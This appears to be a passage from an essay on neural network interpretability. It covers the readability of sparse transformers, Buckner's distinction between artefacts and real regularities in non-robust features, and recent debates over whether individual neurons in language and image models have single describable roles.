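Training for readability directly may be a better way to build it in. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that lets only its most active neurons pass on their values. In the readability test, a language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then predicted from the description alone which of 20 new examples would activate that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network of the same width scored 66.7%. A narrower ordinary network that predicted as well as the sparse one scored 60.5%, so the gain in readability required a much wider network.

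The arithmetic networks are the best counterexample to Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion. Nobody trained these networks to be readable, but researchers explained them in equations that people can follow. An explanation can therefore be faithful and understandable without being a recognisable picture. Defenders of that conclusion can reply that the task was tiny and its mathematics already familiar, and that nobody has produced a comparable account of how a network separates cars from aeroplanes.

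### Artefacts and regularities people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) asks whether useful patterns that people can't read are part of the world. Buckner objects to sorting them only into signal and noise, and adds a third category, artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It helps predict where the light source is, but the lens creates it, and nobody standing in the scene would see it.

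Non-robust features might be by-products of how a network processes real photographs, much as overshoot is a by-product of building a sharp step out of smooth waves. The sum of the waves overshoots next to the step, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot shows where the step is, but the height there is wrong.

Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real, and may explain why a mating display works. Buckner therefore warns against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't perceive it. The main scientific example is protein folding, where the neural network AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it relied on complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule.

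The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to show that prediction alone can't settle which regularities to trust. An object is grue if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", but only the second seems a sensible basis for prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice useful similarities such as greenness. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting the similarities people notice, but doesn't show that the ones they miss are useless.

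Buckner suggests separating artefacts from real regularities by tracing which design choices produce a pattern, checking whether very different methods also find it, and testing whether acting on it changes anything else in the world. For example, engineers traced the checkerboard marks in some computer-generated images to the spacing of a network's filters.

The evidence on these tests is mixed. Non-robust features carry over between architectures, which suggests that they aren't specific to one design, but Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between different ways of learning. The causal test may be too strict, as Buckner accepts for some sciences. A smooth sky helps to identify aeroplanes because the association is real, even though changing the sky would not change the aeroplane. The distinction matters most where a model's answers guide action, as with the medical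 images in which Mouton and colleagues found useful non-robust features.

Buckner also treats "non-robust" as meaning "incomprehensible to humans", which the formal definition does not imply. Whether something is an artefact depends partly on the purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately. Whether people understand a pattern or call it an artefact does not affect whether a model uses it. A classifier could rely entirely on lens flares, and an explanation that left them out would be wrong about the classifier even if it described the scene accurately.

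### Neurons with describable roles

The strongest practical case for readability is that it may be more common than researchers thought. In its earlier work, Anthropic (2023) judged that single neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Inception-V1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread such cases. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures grew out of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do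 it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

A readable neuron is evidence about the model only if the model uses it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off weakly active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, reports that keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in selected parts of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The reply applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, the full explanation of one prediction might become too long to read.

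In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron responded to both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that 99% of neurons have only one role.

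Even if a model's neurons are readable, other parts of it may not be. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons.

Another objection is that these studies mostly describe ordinary inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main reason to study these models was to foresee their behaviour in unexpected situations. The kernel calculations show that a feature that contributes little to the outputs can still dominate the gradient. Neurons that hardly matter on ordinary text might similarly matter a great deal to an attacker.

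Readability can still be a sensible working aim if it helps with practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical uses, shifting away from the long-term aim of decomposing whole networks into readable parts and towards more immediate safety work.

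Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image network Inception-V1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. This is compatible with the claim that ordinary networks rely on patterns people can't read, because a neuron's role describes which photographs activate it, not which pixel patterns it uses to recognise them. For example, the "car" output of any accurate classifier has an obvious role, but a tiny perturbation to the image can still reverse that output. Attacking the readable neurons one at a time would show whether they too depend on fragile patterns.
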